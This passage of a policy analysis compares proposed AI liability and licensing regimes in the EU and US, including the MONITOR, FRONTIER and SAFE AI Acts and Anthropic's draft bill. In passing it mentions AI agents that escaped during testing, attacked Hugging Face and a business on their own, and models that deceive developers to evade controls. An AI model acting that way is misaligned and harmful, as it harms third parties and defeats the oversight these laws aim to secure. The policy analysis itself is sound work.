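The summer's break-ins reopened the debate. In a parliamentary session on October 22, 2026, Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that also covered testing and development, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

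Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules and that the Greens and Socialists were ignoring Europe's need to compete. Síkela also cited the AI Act, along with the Product Liability Directive. Their argument is reasonable when a defective chatbot injures a consumer, but neither law would compensate a European business attacked by a developer's test agent.

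The division was not purely between left and right. Soares reported that Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections along with mandatory testing, incident reporting and liability. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* described a 2025 study for the Legal Affairs Committee that had recommended going further than the original directive by making one operator strictly liable for each high-risk system.

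Restoring the 2022 text unchanged would leave some businesses without a remedy, because it let each country decide which losses can be compensated. French law can compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness, but German law generally does not. If the same agent attacked a French company and a German company in the same way, only the French company might recover its costs.

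## Federal bills that would create a regulator or a licence

Some members of the US Congress want a regulator like the European Union's, and some would also require companies to get its permission before releasing a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act with a Republican, Celeste Maloy. All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

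None of these bills is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### The bargain over state laws

The current bills grew out of a proposal that states give up their own AI laws in return for federal oversight. Congress can displace state laws, which is called preemption, or it can set a minimum standard and let states demand more.

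Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. According to LawAI, Trahan agreed partly because the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed her. In June 2026 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

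During that time, states could not have set rules for training, evaluating or releasing frontier models. They would have kept their consumer protection and product liability laws, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, so California could still have sued OpenAI for misleading the public. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

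The federal duties would have been much like the state duties they replaced. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that large developers would still have had to publish a safety framework. They would also have had to report some incidents in which nobody was hurt, but the draft's definition of an incident, unlike California's, left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls. The public would therefore have lost few existing protections. The bigger loss would have been states' power to go further. No state could have enacted the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases that New York's legislature passed in 2025.

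In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in committee. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, noted that the sponsors' summary named the three state laws the bill would override. The bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. An employee could have reported a danger to the government in confidence, but the bill would not have stopped the company from firing her for it. The commentary called displacing state laws a "bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review. If a court struck down the federal duties but left the preemption in place, developers would face neither set of rules.

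Senate negotiators were working on a similar trade in September. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups urged Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards.

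By December the trade had been abandoned. None of the three current bills preempts stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

Giving up preemption may make a federal law harder to pass, because preemption was a large part of what the industry hoped to gain. In June, OpenAI had proposed that Congress copy the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

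### Who would test a model and who could stop it

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as full licensing. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private auditors would do the testing. Senator Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

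Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private auditors and lets the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. That total included any later "substantial modification", according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Under this wording, a company that substantially changed a downloaded frontier model might have become a frontier developer, however little the change cost.

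Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

| | Who tests the model? | Does release need approval? | Who can block it? | Does it displace state frontier AI laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
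| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | Yes | The new regulator | No |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private auditors | No | The new regulator | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | No, but it must pass government tests first | The Commerce Secretary | No |
| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluators | No | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would let the regulator refuse permission to the lab that promised a month of safety tests and ran them for a weekend, because the evidence was insufficient. The SAFE AI Act would let government evaluators run the missing tests themselves. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an auditor could complain about the shortened tests, but no federal standard would require the full month, so the government would have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to block.

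Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other powers would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, six months after Illinois's audits start. Until then, the lab could release its barely tested model unless officials could show an emergency, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes as "a serious and immediate danger".

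The bill's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already evaluates models for the Commerce Department, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Negligence law has no equivalent. Strict liability discourages a dangerous project only if the developer expects to pay for the harm, and developers are least likely to expect that for the disasters that make people want to slow down.

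### Liability in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues do not mention any need to prove carelessness, which suggests strict liability like that in Trahan's CLAIM Act. The wording may change, since Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on it.

Liability depends largely on whose intention counts. Nobody seems to have intended the break-in at Hugging Face or, in the earlier example, at the furniture wholesaler, so both victims would seem to have a claim. But when a model writes a computer worm at a criminal's request, the user intended the result. If the developer is not liable in that case, the rule covers accidents and leaves misuse to the government's tests and ordinary negligence law. This division has some logic, because no customer or criminal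 shares the blame when an agent acts on its own.

Official approval would be the most important defence. Suppose government evaluators overlook the $40 million precaution in the base example and pass the model without it. A strictly liable developer still saves $100 million in expected damages by taking the precaution, unless passing the tests is a defence. If it is a complete defence, the developer saves nothing, and whatever the evaluators missed goes unfixed. Congress would get more from combining official approval with liability if it let juries consider the tests without treating them as conclusive, as California's SB 813 does with private audits.

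Evaluators inside the company could also make it harder to decide who is at fault. If an agent escaped during a test that federal employees had designed, the developer would blame the government. Anyone the agent harmed would struggle to sue the government, because federal law generally bars claims over officials' discretionary decisions. Victims might recover nothing unless the developer remained liable for everything that happened on its own computers.

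Both halves of the bill would be hard to apply to open-weight models. Evaluators would test the developer's version, but anyone could then download it, remove its safeguards and run it as an agent. If that agent attacked a hospital without being told to, the hospital and the developer would face the same dispute as in the AI LEAD Act, over whether a developer should pay when others change its free model in ways it could foresee but not control. An emergency order would not help, because it could not recall the downloaded copies.

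### Anthropic's draft: a court order instead of a licence

On October 16, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To persuade a federal judge to block a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, Stanciuc reported.

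When the evidence is unclear, licensing keeps a model unreleased, while Anthropic's draft lets the developer go ahead until the government produces enough evidence for a court order. A lab that tested its model for only a weekend would benefit under the draft, because the less it found out, the less evidence the government could show the judge.

The imminence requirement could matter even more. In the base example, the model has a 0.2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which is 100 times the draft's damage threshold. But a judge would probably not call a 0.2% chance imminent, and the court would then have no power to stop a release with an expected cost to the public of $200 million.

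The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model. When a company challenges an agency's decision, courts normally ask whether the decision was reasonable, and in a 1983 case about nuclear waste the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential to an agency's predictions at the frontiers of science. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would instead have to choose between rival experts, much as a jury does in a negligence case.

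Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collected other criticisms, including one from Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode. He pointed out that the judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing it might harm people. This is a fair complaint about the drafting, though a judge could hardly ignore a danger that the whole petition was about.

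The draft also had weak rules for evaluators. They would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a law preempting state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

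The draft would have preempted the same three state laws as the July FRONTIER Act, and would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. OpenAI might have used such a law against California's public nuisance case if the state asked a judge to halt work on a particular model. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to obtain an order restricting a frontier model.

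An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim said the draft had better provisions on security and on models that escape containment than the July FRONTIER Act. Involving a judge also makes sense, because the Commerce Secretary works for the President and could use a power to block models to punish a company. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic seemed more worried about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

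Congress could adopt judicial review without the rest of the draft. It could let officials halt a release for two weeks and require them to go to court for anything longer. That would protect a company from a lasting political ban without letting it release a dangerous model while the case was being argued.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some other criticisms.

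### Too few inspectors, and too close to the companies

The value of a licence depends on the quality of the examination behind it. Ball observed that developers update their models almost weekly. If six developers each released one update a week and every review took a month, about 26 reviews would be under way at any time. The European unit that evaluates models started with 36 people, which would allow about 1.4 people per review.

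The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section-by-Section*. At $300,000 a person, that could pay for about 330 people, or 12 or 13 for each review, if CAISI spent nothing on computing power or its other work. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. A regulator with less money would have to skip minor updates, and a developer could then avoid review of a large change by making it in small steps.

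Reviews also delay useful models. In the base example, making a developer take a precaution it had skipped leaves society $60 million better off. Suppose that one model in four lacks the precaution and that each day of delay costs the developer and its customers $1 million. Reviewing every model is then worth an average of $15 million per model, which justifies a delay of about 15 days. If disaster were ten times as likely, both with and without the precaution, a delay of 240 days would be justified. People who disagree about licensing often disagree mainly about how likely disaster is.

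Private auditors would ease the staff shortage, but developers that choose and pay their own auditors tend to get lenient ones. Government evaluators don't depend on the companies for fees, but after months in the same building they may come to see things as the companies do, or hope for better-paid jobs with them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates its resident inspectors between plants partly for this reason.

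Aviation shows how badly a licensing system can fail. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve every new airliner, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. It approved the plane in 2017 without fully understanding a flight control system that could repeatedly push the nose down. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the system. The approval did not stop the victims' families from suing Boeing, which is a good argument against making a licence a complete defence.

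Large companies might also welcome a licence because it keeps out competitors. This is a smaller problem while only models that are very expensive to train need one. A $20 million review would add a fifth to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train. The problem would grow if the regulator lowered its threshold to cover cheaper models, which it may have to do as training becomes more efficient.

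A licence to release a model also does not cover what happens before release. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, and the MONITOR Act would require approval only for release. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, but even its tests might come too late, because the agents escaped during a test. The regulator would have to set rules for the sandbox and the monitoring as well as judge the finished model. A developer could still break those rules secretly, as it could under a duty of care, but evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice than an attorney general or a victim.

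### Constitutional and administrative challenges

A company denied a licence could sue, and its most ambitious argument would be that the licence requirement violates the First Amendment. American courts are deeply suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged a rule that required a licence to put encryption software on the internet. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licence requirement was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rule before the court could decide.

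Bernstein's argument best fits open-weight models, whose developers publish them. But nobody can read billions of numerical weights the way programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Courts have also allowed more regulation of what software does than of what it expresses. A licence that depends on whether an agent can break into computer networks should therefore be easier to defend than one that depends on what a chatbot tells people about viruses. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American users, which suggests that courts would give a lot of weight to a well-documented threat to national security.

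If courts did treat releasing a model as speech, the MONITOR Act might need a process rather like Anthropic's, at least for open-weight models. The Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system in 1965 because it left cinema owners to challenge a refusal in court. The Court held that the censor must go to a judge quickly and prove that the film can lawfully be banned. The comparison supports putting the burden on the government, but not waiting until a catastrophe is imminent.

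Laws that require only disclosure also carry some legal risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content, because the law forced them to speak about controversial subjects. AI companies could make the same argument about having to publish their views on catastrophic risk, though a report on a product's test results looks more like an ordinary safety disclosure.

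The more routine problems would come from administrative law. Before enforcing a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons for the final version, a process that often takes more than a year. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of accepting the agency's reasonable reading. A vague phrase such as "unacceptably dangerous" would invite lawsuits over every important licence refusal.

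The Supreme Court also wants clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance. The SAFE AI Act's express power to limit the growth of capabilities would help, because CAISI could hardly claim that power under a general instruction to promote safety. On fines, the Court ruled in 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because defendants have a right to a jury. Depending on how Congress defined the offences, the Commerce Department might have to sue developers to fine them, as attorneys general already do.

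Courts can suspend a new regulation while they consider a challenge, and a case that reaches the Supreme Court can take years. Under the Great American AI Act, such a suspension could have left developers with few specific federal or state rules on frontier AI. The three current bills preserve stronger state laws, so developers would still have to follow those laws while the federal case continued.
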